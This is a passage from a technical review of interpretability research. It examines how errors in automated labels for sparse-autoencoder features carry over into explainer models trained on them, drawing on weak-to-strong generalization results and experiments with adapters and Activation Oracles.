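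Open-ended labels can meet some of this approach's requirements. Labeling is inexpensive enough for developers to use several label writers, although the developers would have to group the labels by meaning to find agreement. Independence is harder if all the writers receive the same snippets. Giving each writer different snippets would remove the errors that come from a particular sample, but not a shared habit of writing generic labels. Generation and detection scores are a more independent check because they depend on when the feature fires.

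Lang and colleagues cite evidence that most methods for combining simple labeling rules barely improve on a majority vote once a final model has been trained on the combined labels.

### When a student exceeds its supervisor

In research on weak-to-strong generalization, a less capable model, the supervisor, writes the training labels for a more capable one, the student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small language models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained larger models from the GPT-4 family on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger models on correct labels. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

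(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor's accuracy is 60 percent, its student's is 75, and a student trained on correct labels reaches 90, the supervisor's student has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to zero percent with the weakest supervisors but more than 40 percent when supervisor and student were closer in size. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent.

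Students also learned their supervisors' errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When students were much larger than their supervisors, their accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, so they were not just memorizing repeated examples. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak required correct labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that fits the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover nothing. A statistically consistent training method does not prevent this, because it converges to the best predictor of the labels, including the wrong ones.

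Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues increased this effect by adding a loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the added loss raised the recovered share on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. In an explainer, such a loss would strengthen whichever description the explainer already favors. This would help if pretraining had made the right description likely, but it could also reinforce the description "narrative text".

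Most theories of these results agree that a student improves on its supervisor when something keeps it from fitting the supervisor's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier work: the student may have greater representational capacity or stronger regularization, or its training may stop before it fits the errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyzes early stopping in a simple network. The student learns the components of the supervisor's answers up to the complexity of the true function, while its more complex components barely change from their starting values.

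Lang and colleagues give an example in which the student's representation determines whether it improves on the rule that labels its training data. The rule labels reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". A classifier that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly and learn nothing else. A linear classifier that uses sentence representations from a pretrained language model does better than the rule on the reviews the rule covers, and also works on reviews with neither word.

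The supervisor's overall accuracy is a poor predictor of what the student will learn, because the student filters out errors it can't represent and inherits the rest. In an example from Li and Cai, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

Activation explainers differ from this setup because the explainer is often smaller than the model that wrote its labels. But the label writer also works from text snippets, while the explainer works from the feature's direction. If a feature's 40 snippets happen to be mostly about soldiers, the label writer may call it "military history". The direction doesn't predict this accident of sampling, so the explainer should tend to filter it out. However, if the label writer describes every feature with unclear inputs as "narrative text", the explainer can learn to do the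 same. By this reasoning, explainers could be more accurate than their labels and still share the labels' systematic errors.

The errors may also grow when the explainer has to describe inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites evidence that confidently wrong labels do far more damage when a student model is given such inputs. An explainer trained on single feature directions is in this situation whenever it receives a whole activation.

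## Measured errors in feature labels

Most feature labels are informative but imprecise. Paulo and colleagues tested labels for more than 500 features of Google's language model Gemma 2 9B. A judge used each label to predict which passages activated the feature. The median accuracy was 74 percent. With random labels, accuracy was 51 percent, about the same as guessing. For a quarter of the features, accuracy with the real labels was 63 percent or less.

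These figures combine vague, narrow and wrong labels. In theory, an explainer averages out faults that vary from feature to feature but copies faults that follow a pattern, so the causes of the errors matter more than the overall error rate.

### How often labels fail

Labels do worse when a language model has to write new text from them. Pepper and colleagues tested two sets of labels for Llama-3.1-8B this way. With labels from the Llama Scope autoencoders, 37 percent of the texts activated the intended feature, and about a third of the features never activated. With labels from the company Goodfire, 51 percent of the texts activated the feature, and 13 percent of the features never activated. A failed text doesn't prove that the label is false, because a true label can be too broad to guide the model.

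Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, used an easier test. A language model wrote five sentences that should activate a feature according to its label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average than the other five. For autoencoders trained on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, only about 57 percent of ordinary labels passed.

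Some features may have no good label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested features without using labels. They looked at five snippets, four that activated a feature and one that didn't, and tried to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Over 56 features of a small language model, they were right 65 percent of the time on average, but less than 30 percent of the time for one feature in seven. If people can't see what a feature's snippets have in common, a label writer will probably invent a pattern.

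Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, tried to distinguish faults in the features from faults in the language models that labeled them. Three interpretability researchers used their software to assess the 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, each with labels from three language models. Each researcher judged between 85 and 106 features, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. By this method, 45 to 51 percent of the features had good labels. Another 43 to 46 percent fired on snippets with no coherent pattern, and the language models had missed a coherent pattern in only 5 to 9 percent.

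These totals are unreliable because nearly all the judgments in them come from the classifier. Among the features that the researchers judged themselves, only 18 to 24 percent had no coherent pattern, about half the share in the totals. Kim and colleagues scored both sets of judgments against a reference set, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives each category equal weight. The researchers' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29.

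### The causes of 100 zero scores

Li and colleagues had a language model score their explainer's descriptions of features against the labels on Neuronpedia. They then examined by hand 100 descriptions that had received the lowest score, zero, and decided what had gone wrong in each.

| Cause of the zero score | Share |
|---|---|
| The original label was ambiguous or wrong | 43.5% |
| The explainer was wrong | 27% |
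| The feature fires too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| The judge was wrong | 11% |

One of these features fires on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its Neuronpedia label is "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The explainer correctly described it as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", but the judge gave this description a score of zero because it didn't match the label.

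Li and colleagues chose these 100 cases because of their low scores, so the 43.5 percent is not the error rate of feature labels in general. The explainer's average score was about 0.76 out of 1, so at most about 24 percent of its descriptions could have scored zero. If the 100 cases are typical of those, poor labels caused zero scores for at most roughly 10 percent of the features. This limit leaves out features with higher scores, which may include many more poor labels.

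The selection also hides the errors that matter most for training, which are the ones the explainer has copied. If a label is wrong and the explainer has learned the same mistake, the two descriptions match and the judge gives a high score. Almost all the label errors in the sample are therefore ones the explainer did not copy, so the sample doesn't show how many it did copy.

### Labels written from the strongest examples

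Paulo and colleagues use one feature to show how labels written only from the passages that activate a feature most strongly turn out too narrow. The feature fires on "buffer" in several senses, and also on "buff", "buffs" and the television character's name "Buffy". The label writer saw only the strongest passages at first, and described buffers as things that separate or protect. A label written from passages across the whole range of activation strengths also covered the other words, and raised the judge's detection accuracy from 74 to 93 percent.

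Almost all of a feature's activations are weaker than the 20 or 40 strongest, so an explainer that reads whole activations will mostly receive features at strengths the label writer never saw. Strong and weak passages can also differ in content. In another test, Paulo and Belrose gave a language model five snippets that all activated the same feature, one of them at a different strength. When four snippets came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, the model found the odd one 51 percent of the time. It would have been right only about 20 percent of the time if a feature meant the same thing at every strength. The model did no better than chance when most of the snippets were weak, so the test gives a clear result only when most snippets are strong.

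Labels written this way all omit some weak use of the feature, such as "Buffy", though the omitted use differs from label to label. An explainer that pools similar features can correct a wrong label if most of the neighboring labels are right, but it can't restore the weak uses if all of the neighboring labels omit them too.

Sampling evenly from all activation strengths can produce the opposite fault. For a feature that fires on descriptions of food, often leftovers, a label written from the passages that activated it most strongly had a detection accuracy of 89 percent. Given passages from the whole range, the label writer instead described words near prepositions, articles and expressions of quantity. That label scored 54 percent, close to guessing, and would also fit thousands of other features.

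A better label writer doesn't solve the problem. Paulo and colleagues found that labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than labels by the open model Llama 3.1 70B, and that both scored about as well as labels written by a person. They had not tuned their prompts for Claude, but the similar scores suggest that the choice of snippets limits label quality more than the writer's ability does.

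### Why broad labels can score well

The simulator score can miss labels that are too broad, so pipelines can't rely on it to filter out bad labels. EleutherAI illustrates this with a feature that fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

Researchers often compute the simulator score only on passages that activate the feature. Suppose half of those passages contain "don't stop", the other half contain "won't stop", and "stop" appears nowhere else in them. The broad label then predicts the feature perfectly on these passages. Suppose also that only one "stop" in five follows either contraction in ordinary text. The correlations would be roughly as follows.

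| Label | Activating passages only | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The usual test would score the broad label higher, although the narrow one predicts the feature better in ordinary text. Adding a few random passages changes little, because few of them contain "stop". Paulo and colleagues point out that detection tests with random passages have the same weakness. If the comparison passages don't contain the word on which a feature fires, the test can't show whether the feature depends on context. Passages that activate similar features would be a harder test, and Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels didn't distinguish between such features.

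The generation score does penalize the broad label. If a language model writes ordinary sentences with "stop" in them, only about one in five will activate the feature. But some pipelines choose labels by simulator score. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the research lab Transluce generates several descriptions of each unit in a model and keeps the one that scores best. If the scoring passages lack counterexamples, this procedure makes labels too broad across the whole dataset.

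### Languages, scripts and rewordings

A label such as "political leaders" suggests that the feature fires on political leaders in any language. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in two scripts, Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert one into the other without loss. If a feature responds differently to the two versions of a sentence, the cause must be the script, because the words and meaning are the same.

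Karne used autoencoders for Gemma 3 27B, with 16,384 features per layer, and recorded which features were active at the last token of each sentence. To find features that track meaning, Karne kept those that fired on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase. A language model then discarded features whose Neuronpedia labels described wording or language instead of content. The miss rate is how often the remaining features failed to fire on another version of the sentence.

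| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to fire on Serbian versions of sentences about four times as often as on reworded English ones. A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on every version of a sentence about a Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic.

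The selection method exaggerates the gap between the languages. Every feature in the test had already fired on an English and a Russian version of the sentence, which makes further misses in those languages less likely. Karne therefore treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The comparison of the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, since neither script was used to select features. At layer 53, the miss rate was 1.35 times as high for Cyrillic as for Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48).

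Karne repeated the analysis with labels from a second language model and found almost the same ratio, 1.36. This is weaker evidence about labels than it may seem, because the miss rate depends on when the features fire, and the labels only determine which features stay in the test. Removing that filter also made no significant difference. The study mainly shows that the features have a narrower range than their labels imply. It leaves open whether a more general feature fires in place of the missing one, in which case the model may still represent the meaning.

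A manual check found that the labels were mostly accurate for the features' strongest examples, which makes the error hard to notice. If those examples are mostly in English, every label writer who works from them will leave out any limit to English, and so will an explainer trained on the labels.

### What a feature causes

Ordinary labels describe the text that activates a feature but not what the feature does to the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they strengthened it, the model wrote more about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but a label based only on the activating text would not mention war.

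To find such effects, Gur-Arieh and colleagues multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for each possible next token:

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, W is the matrix and w contains one score per token. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest scores, and a language model writes a label from those tokens. A second method strengthens the feature while the model reads random text, then records which tokens become more likely.

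They then tested whether each label matched the feature's effect. They strengthened either the labeled feature or one of two others while the model continued prompts such as "I think". A judge chose which of the three sets of texts fitted the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For the activations of Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49 percent of the time with ordinary labels and 57 percent with labels based on the tokens a feature promotes. Ordinary labels usually did better on the test of what activates the feature, and labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually beat either kind alone on both tests.

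The two kinds of label often differ even when both are accurate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent, they described different but complementary aspects, as in the war example. For another 23 percent, the label based on promoted tokens was a more general version of the ordinary one, and for the remaining 13 percent, the two had no clear relation. Disagreement is probably greater among all features, since this sample included only those whose labels had passed both tests.

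An explainer trained on labels that leave out a feature's effects also learns to leave them out. The tokens a feature promotes depend only on its direction and fixed parts of the model, so the explainer might be able to infer them from its input. But if the training label is "business competition", any probability the explainer gives to "war" increases its loss.

Some features get useless labels for the same reason. EleutherAI describes one that fires on a mixture of function words and punctuation and promotes "she", "her" and "herself". A label writer that sees only the activating text has little information about the feature and may write a generic label. The explainer could then learn to give all features of this kind generic labels.

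### One label for 51 features

Pepper and colleagues found that 51 features in one of Goodfire's autoencoders share the generic label "The assistant should complete a code snippet". One of these features activated on only 2 percent of the texts written to fit the label. It responds to code that handles events such as mouse clicks. Pepper and colleagues' adapter, which was not trained on this feature, described it as "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and this description scored 100 percent.

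The 51 features are only about one in a thousand of the labeled ones, and Pepper and colleagues say they picked a striking example. But in the Goodfire set for the 8-billion-parameter model, they also found 30 features out of 4,541 for which the label and all its paraphrases scored zero, while a description from an explainer scored 10 out of 10. In the Llama Scope set, the same was true of 87 out of 3,243, or 2.7 percent. These are only the clearest failures, so the share of labels that don't work is at least this high.

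Of the errors in these datasets, a repeated label is the most similar to the concentrated errors that are a problem in theory. Pooling can correct the label if the 51 features that share it are spread among others with specific labels, such as "error messages" or "loops over lists", but not if the explainer mainly confuses the 51 with one another. In the one case that Pepper and colleagues describe in detail, the adapter did not repeat the label.

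### Gaps in the dictionary

Even if every feature had a correct label, the labels would not cover the reconstruction error, which is the part of an activation that its features don't account for. An explainer that receives the whole activation receives this error too, but training on feature labels never rewards it for describing the error.

Features can also divide a concept in arbitrary ways. In the autoencoder that Kim and colleagues studied, one feature fires on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state". A second feature fires only on "state". Researchers call this absorption. The first feature seems to track a concept, but it has an arbitrary exception on which another feature fires. Each label looks accurate by itself, and only a comparison of the two reveals the exception. An explainer would learn that the first feature means "words starting with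 'sta'", which is false for "state", one of the most common such words.

The three researchers counted 57, 18 and 42 features out of 16,384 as such arbitrary splits, or at most 0.35 percent. These counts are probably too low, since their software compared only features with fairly similar directions and the results included only 23 to 44 percent of the split features in the reference set.

Other features have no label because they never fire on the text that the pipeline uses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that these "dead" features make up as much as 29 percent of some Gemma 2 dictionaries. Many of them can fire on other inputs. By writing new inputs based on the tokens that each feature promotes, they activated 62 percent of the dead features in autoencoders trained on whole activations, but only 9 percent in those trained on the output of a single component of each layer. The share of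 features that never fire also depends heavily on the choice of text. In the large dictionary where 15 percent of the features never fired on web text, Paulo and colleagues found that only 1 percent never fired on a collection closer to the autoencoder's training data.

A concept may also have no feature of its own, though the evidence for this is indirect. Paulo and colleagues compared two dictionaries for the same model. About 30 percent of the features in the 131,000-feature dictionary fired fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with about 10 percent in the 16,000-feature dictionary. They suggest that the larger dictionary has learned more features specific to its training data. If so, the smaller one has no separate features for many rare topics, and its feature labels can't identify those topics.

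### Which errors training should remove

Pooling corrects a label error only if the labels of similar features contain the right answer and the explainer can't predict the error from the feature's direction. The table applies these conditions to the errors described above. Its last column is a prediction from theory.

| Error in the labels | Do similar features have the right answer in their labels? | Expected result |
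|---|---|---|
| An unrelated label, as for "rather than" | Usually | Mostly cancels |
| A generic label that many features share | Only if specific labels are common among them | Cancels in some groups, copied in others |
| Weak uses missing from labels based on the strongest examples | Rarely | Copied as an omission |
| No mention of limits to certain languages or scripts | Rarely | Copied |
| No mention of what the feature causes | Rarely | Copied as an omission |
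| An invented label for a feature with no clear pattern | There is no right answer | The explainer also invents a description |
| Content outside the dictionary | No | Copied as an omission |

Incorrect labels are the easiest errors to remove because they conflict with the labels of similar features, as when a feature that fires on "rather than" is labeled as being about algorithms. Omissions don't cause this conflict, so if every label in a group leaves out the same thing, the explainer can fit them all perfectly and still leave it out.

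None of these studies measured how common each kind of error is in a random sample of labels. To find out, researchers would have to choose features at random, test each label against the feature's weak activations, its activations in several languages and its effects, and then check whether the labels of similar features contain the same errors.

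## Experiments with explainers trained on feature labels

Explainers can describe features better than the labels they were trained on, but how much better depends on the test. Pepper and colleagues trained explainers that outscored their labels, and so did Li and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues first discarded the weakest labels, and their explainer did not outscore the remaining ones.

The most informative tests use features absent from training. The explainer can't have memorized their labels, so its descriptions show what it learned from the labels of other features. It may have copied patterns those labels share, or averaged out faults that vary between labels. It may also draw on what the language model learned before this training.

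Agreement with the original labels can't show whether an explainer's descriptions are more accurate than those labels. Meng and colleagues, for example, score their explainer by how often its descriptions match filtered Neuronpedia labels, so a description that corrects a bad label counts as an error. To test for improvement, researchers have to score both the descriptions and the labels against the feature's behavior.

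### Adapters from one number to a full matrix

Pepper and colleagues kept the language model frozen and compared adapters of increasing size. The smallest one with trained values multiplies the vector v by a learned number α. The next adds a learned vector b, called the bias:

f(v) = αv + b

This adapter stretches and shifts every vector in the same way, regardless of its direction. A larger adapter adds the term ABᵀv, where A and B are matrices with, for example, 64 columns each, so it can respond separately to 64 patterns in the vector. The largest adapter computes Wv + b, where W is a full matrix that can map any direction to any other.

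Pepper and colleagues trained these adapters on Llama Scope features from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They then measured the average loss per token on the labels of held-out features.

| Adapter | Trained values | Loss on held-out features |
|---|---|---|
| v, unchanged | 0 | 4.83 |
| αv | 1 | 4.54 |
| αv + b | 4,097 | 1.79 |
| αv + ABᵀv + b, 64 columns | 528,000 | 1.62 |
| Wv + b | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

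Adding the bias lowers the loss by 2.76, about 85 percent of the best adapter's total improvement. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token of a label rises from about 1 percent with only α to 17 percent with the bias.

But the bias is the same for every feature, so it can't carry information about how features differ. It lowers the loss by making the model more likely to produce the kind of text that labels contain. Much of the improvement may therefore come from predicting how labels are worded rather than from describing features more accurately.

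### The default description

Pepper and colleagues isolated the effect of the bias by giving their adapters a vector of zeros. The adapter trained on Llama Scope labels produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics". The adapter trained on Goodfire labels produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". An adapter trained on Wikipedia topics instead of features produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin".

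Each output resembles a typical label from the adapter's training data. The bias acts as a default description that the model uses when the vector provides little information. An explainer can therefore produce a fluent, specific description in the style of its labels even when the vector contains nothing to describe.

In another experiment, Pepper and colleagues rewrote all the Goodfire labels in capital letters and trained a new adapter on them. They tested it on 1,000 held-out features, multiplying each vector by six different scaling factors.

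| Strength | Descriptions in capitals | Generation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28% |
| 1.3 | 99% | 41% |
| 2.1 | 80% | 43% |
| 3.4 | 17% | 39% |
| 5.5 | 1% | 25% |

The descriptions are most accurate at intermediate strengths. At low strengths, the bias dominates, so the descriptions are in capitals but often wrong. At high strengths, the vector outweighs the bias, and the descriptions lose the capitals and some of their accuracy.

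This is close to a controlled test of a fault that every label shares. The adapter copied the fault, as theory predicts. It also used capitals for features outside the training set, so it had learned to use them generally. This did little harm because capital letters don't change the meaning of a label. When Pepper and colleagues chose the best of six descriptions for each feature, the adapter scored 61 percent, compared with 62 percent for one trained on ordinary labels. A shared fault in meaning, such as never mentioning weak uses of a feature, would do more harm and might be harder to remove by changing the strength.

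### Memorized labels

The adapter with a full matrix had the opposite problem, because much of what it learned applied only to individual training features. Its loss was 0.64 on the features it was trained on but 1.74 on held-out features, which means it gave the correct next token a typical probability of 53 percent for labels it had seen and 17 percent for labels it hadn't.

Stopping early did not solve the problem. After one pass through the data, the full matrix already had a higher held-out loss than the best smaller adapter (1.69 versus 1.66), and the smaller adapter kept improving for two more passes.

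Memorization is possible here because the tens of thousands of feature vectors spread across nearly all of the 4,096 dimensions of the activation space, which lets a full matrix act almost like a lookup table. The Wikipedia topic vectors are much less spread out, with more than 90 percent of their variance in about 200 dimensions. On these vectors, the full matrix did better than any smaller adapter. Given six attempts, it identified the correct topic out of about 50,000 for 94 percent of held-out vectors, compared with about 1 percent for the untrained method.

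The topic vectors also come with about 17 descriptions each, while features have only one label. To test whether this difference mattered, Pepper and colleagues gave each feature five paraphrases of its label, but the full matrix still overfitted. Its held-out loss was lowest about a third of the way through the first pass, when each feature had appeared about twice, and then rose. The loss on held-out topics kept falling even with only one label per topic. More wordings of the same label therefore don't stop an explainer from memorizing it, and they can't correct errors in its meaning.

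Small adapters avoid memorizing labels, but they still learn patterns that the labels share through their bias term. This fits the theory of label noise, in which limited capacity protects against scattered errors but not concentrated ones.

### Scores above the labels

The strongest evidence that an explainer can outperform the labels it was trained on comes from Llama-3.3-70B, for which Pepper and colleagues trained adapters on Goodfire labels. On held-out features, the best adapter's descriptions had a generation score of about 70 percent, compared with about 60 percent for paraphrases of the original labels, about 50 percent for the labels themselves, and just under 50 percent for the untrained method. Some of these figures differ by up to five points between versions of the paper, but the order is the same. The adapters also had better detection scores than the labels.

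The comparison with paraphrases is fairer because the test selects the best of several descriptions. For each feature, the adapter produces six descriptions at six strengths. The program scores all of them, keeps the best and scores it again on newly written text, so that a description that won by luck doesn't keep its inflated score. Selection can't improve on the original label repeated six times, but with the original plus five paraphrases there is at least a choice of wording.

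Even this comparison favors the adapter, because the paraphrases all have the same meaning, while six strengths can produce six different guesses about what the feature does. If each guess had an independent 30 percent chance of being right, at least one of the six would be right 88 percent of the time. A closer comparison would use six labels that a language model wrote independently from different snippets.

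The experiment with capital letters suggests how much selection matters. That adapter scored 43 percent at the best single strength and 61 percent when descriptions were selected from six strengths. The original Goodfire labels for the same 8-billion-parameter model scored 59 percent without selection and 62 percent with selection among paraphrases. So at this size, the explainer probably exceeds its original labels only slightly, and only if its descriptions are tested and the bad ones rejected. The test requires the autoencoder and the subject model, but no human checking.

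Results on other features are weaker. On Llama Scope features, the best adapter and the labels had similar detection scores. On Gemma 2 9B features, the best adapter had a generation score of 38.9 percent, compared with 32.6 percent for the original labels and 39.1 percent for paraphrases, so better wording alone could explain the adapter's gain over the labels.

Pepper and colleagues also select a separate description for each measure, so a feature's high scores on both may come from different descriptions. For one feature of the 70B model, the description with the best detection score was "Technical code documentation and explanatory text". It scored 0.86 on detection, but none of the text written to fit it activated the feature. The description with the best generation score was "A CMake variable that holds the path to a library or executable" (CMake is a tool for building software). All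 the text written to fit it activated the feature, but it scored zero on detection. This is one of the most extreme cases that Pepper and colleagues found, and the broad description would mislead anyone who took it as a full account of the feature.

### Averaging or prior knowledge

Pepper and colleagues explain the gains by comparing the adapter to a regression line, which can be closer to the truth than the individual noisy points it was fitted to. If the comparison holds, more labels should help, because the explainer can average over more errors. Scores did rise with the number of training labels, though the gains were small beyond 20,000 to 30,000. Scores on Llama Scope features rose in nearly the same way, although the training labels came from Goodfire, so the adapter was learning more than patterns specific to one dataset.

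But the language model also contributes knowledge that doesn't come from the labels. The adapter trained only on Wikipedia topics, without any feature labels, scored about 10 points higher than the untrained method on Llama features. Its gain must come from learning the general task of describing a vector, because it had no feature labels whose errors it could average out. On Gemma features, the same kind of training lowered the score from 28.5 percent to between 16.5 and 26.1 percent.

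The experiments by Li and colleagues separate the two contributions more clearly. They started with a copy of the subject model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the explainer, trained it on Neuronpedia labels, and held out 1,550 features for testing. The table shows simulator scores multiplied by 100.

| Method | Single features | Whole activations | Differences between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
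| Llama-3.1-8B, low-rank training | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on the same labels | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Untrained, best of five strengths | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Nearest neighbor | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Original labels | 43.3 | none exist | none exist |

The nearest-neighbor method labels a new feature by copying the label of the training feature with the most similar direction. It scored 10 points below the original labels, while the trained explainer scored about 2 points above them, so the explainer must do more than look up a similar feature. This small lead over the labels is statistically significant for the better of the two training methods.

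Qwen3-8B learned from the same labels but scored below them. It had the same opportunity to average out errors, so averaging alone doesn't explain why the Llama explainer did better. A likely reason is that the Llama explainer began with internal representations almost identical to those it had to describe. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-3.1-70B as the explainer. It scored 39.5 on single features with a randomly initialized map from the smaller model's vectors to its own, and 45.2 when they first trained the map to align the two models' activations.

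The number of training labels also mattered. With labels for 0.8 percent of the training features, or 1,024 per layer, the Llama explainer had a simulator score of about 36 on single features, which was 80 percent of its final score. This was no better than the untrained method and well below the original labels, which the explainer exceeded only with many more training labels. The result is consistent with averaging, which requires many labels for similar features, but extra labels could also help the explainer learn a better mapping from directions to words.

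Two explainers can match the labels about equally well but differ in how well their descriptions predict the features. Li and colleagues also had a language model compare each description with the original label. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.1 out of 100 on this comparison, and the base version scored 76.2. However, the instruction-tuned version had a lower simulator score, at 42.7 compared with 45.1.

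Li and colleagues trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels, so it learned which activation patterns usually go with a given label, including any mistakes that many labels share. For example, if labels never specify whether a feature is limited to certain languages, the simulator is unlikely to predict such a limit or to score a description higher for mentioning one. If an explainer's descriptions score higher than the labels, this is therefore good evidence that the explainer corrected some individual errors, but weak evidence that it corrected shared ones.

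### From single features to whole activations

Li and colleagues trained their explainer only on single features, but it also outperformed the other methods on whole activations from web text. It scored about 50, against 43 for the untrained method and 39 for the nearest neighbor. On differences between the activations of two similar sentences, such as one about Paris and one about Rome, it scored 32 to 34, while the others scored about 20.

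This transfer is encouraging, but the score doesn't show how much of the mixture of features the explainer described. If the feature directions are at right angles to one another, the alignment with a whole activation x that the simulator has to predict at token t is, apart from constant terms,

a(t) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) fᵢ(t)

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i. Features that are strong in x therefore count for more. Suppose that the strengths vary independently and equally across tokens, and that the simulator perfectly predicts every feature that the description names. If N is the set of named features, the correlation is

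r = √( Σ_N fᵢ(x)² / Σ_all fᵢ(x)² )

In the earlier example of 80 active features, one has a strength of 20, nine have a strength of 5 and seventy have a strength of 0.5. A description that names only the strongest feature would have a simulator score of 0.79 and a recall of 1.25 percent. A description that names all seventy weak features would have a score of 0.17 and a recall of 87.5 percent.

If all 80 features were equally strong, a description would have to cover 20 of them to score 0.50. The measured score of about 50 out of 100 could therefore reflect very different levels of recall. Real features don't meet these assumptions exactly, and real simulators make mistakes, but naming the main theme still raises the score more than covering the active set does.

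Generation and detection scores for single features can't measure recall either, because each test involves only one feature. An explainer may describe each of 80 features well when it sees them one at a time and still mention only one when they appear together. However, Meng and colleagues report that when they injected several feature directions at once, their explainer wrote a description that combined the meanings. This shows that an explainer trained on single labels can describe more than one feature at once, although a few chosen directions are a much easier case than 80 features of different strengths.

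### Filtered labels and the Activation Oracle

Karvonen and colleagues tried adding feature labels to the training data of their Activation Oracle for Qwen3-8B. They took 20,000 features from each of three layers and labeled them with an automatic pipeline that used GPT-5 mini. They kept only the labels with a detection score above 80 percent, about three quarters of the total. The labels cost about $1,000.

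Karvonen and colleagues turned each of these labels into four yes-or-no questions and trained the explainer to answer them, rather than to write the labels. For a feature labeled as sports stadium scenes, the explainer might have to answer yes to questions about sports and stadiums and no to questions about libraries and hospitals. In a separate task, it had to predict the five passages that most strongly activate a feature.

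The explainer became much better at describing features but did not beat the GPT-5 mini baseline. It improved modestly on some classification tasks. On the auditing tasks, which test whether an explainer can uncover what a model learned during fine-tuning, it barely improved, and some results got slightly worse.

| | Pepper and colleagues, 70B | Li and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
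| Labels | Goodfire | Neuronpedia | GPT-5 mini pipeline, detection above 80% |
| Training target | Label text | Label text | Yes-or-no answers and activating passages |
| Main comparison | Generation score, best of six | Simulator score | Detection evaluation |
| Result | 70 versus 50 for labels and 60 for paraphrases | 45 versus 43 for labels | Not above the baseline |

Several differences could explain why this explainer did not outperform the labels it was trained on. One is that filtering removes the worst labels, which are the easiest to improve on. For the 70B model, roughly half of the texts written from Goodfire labels fail to activate the intended feature, so an explainer has a lot of room to improve on those labels. It has much less room when a label already lets a judge sort more than 80 percent of passages correctly.

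Detection scores may also favor the labels, because detection tests use the same kind of passages that the label writer saw and the explainer didn't. The labels also did relatively better on detection than on generation in Pepper and colleagues' experiments on Llama Scope. If Karvonen and colleagues compared the explainer with the filtered labels on the same detection scores they used for filtering, the labels had a further advantage, because some had passed the filter by luck.

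The training targets could also matter. Four yes-or-no answers contain at most four bits of information, so they can't convey everything in a label. An explainer could answer all four questions about the stadium feature correctly without learning whether it responds to stadiums, arenas or racetracks. A concept also counts as absent if the label writer didn't mention it. This is usually right for an unrelated concept such as hospitals, but it would teach the explainer a false answer wherever the label was incomplete.

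Karvonen and colleagues published no numbers for this experiment and did not vary the filter, the score and the targets separately, so the cause remains uncertain. The weak auditing results are easier to interpret, because the Activation Oracle had already learned from about a million examples based on whole activations, and training on single features added little to that. Li and colleagues' explainer had no such examples, so it could learn much more about whole activations from single features.

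### The hidden intermediate entity

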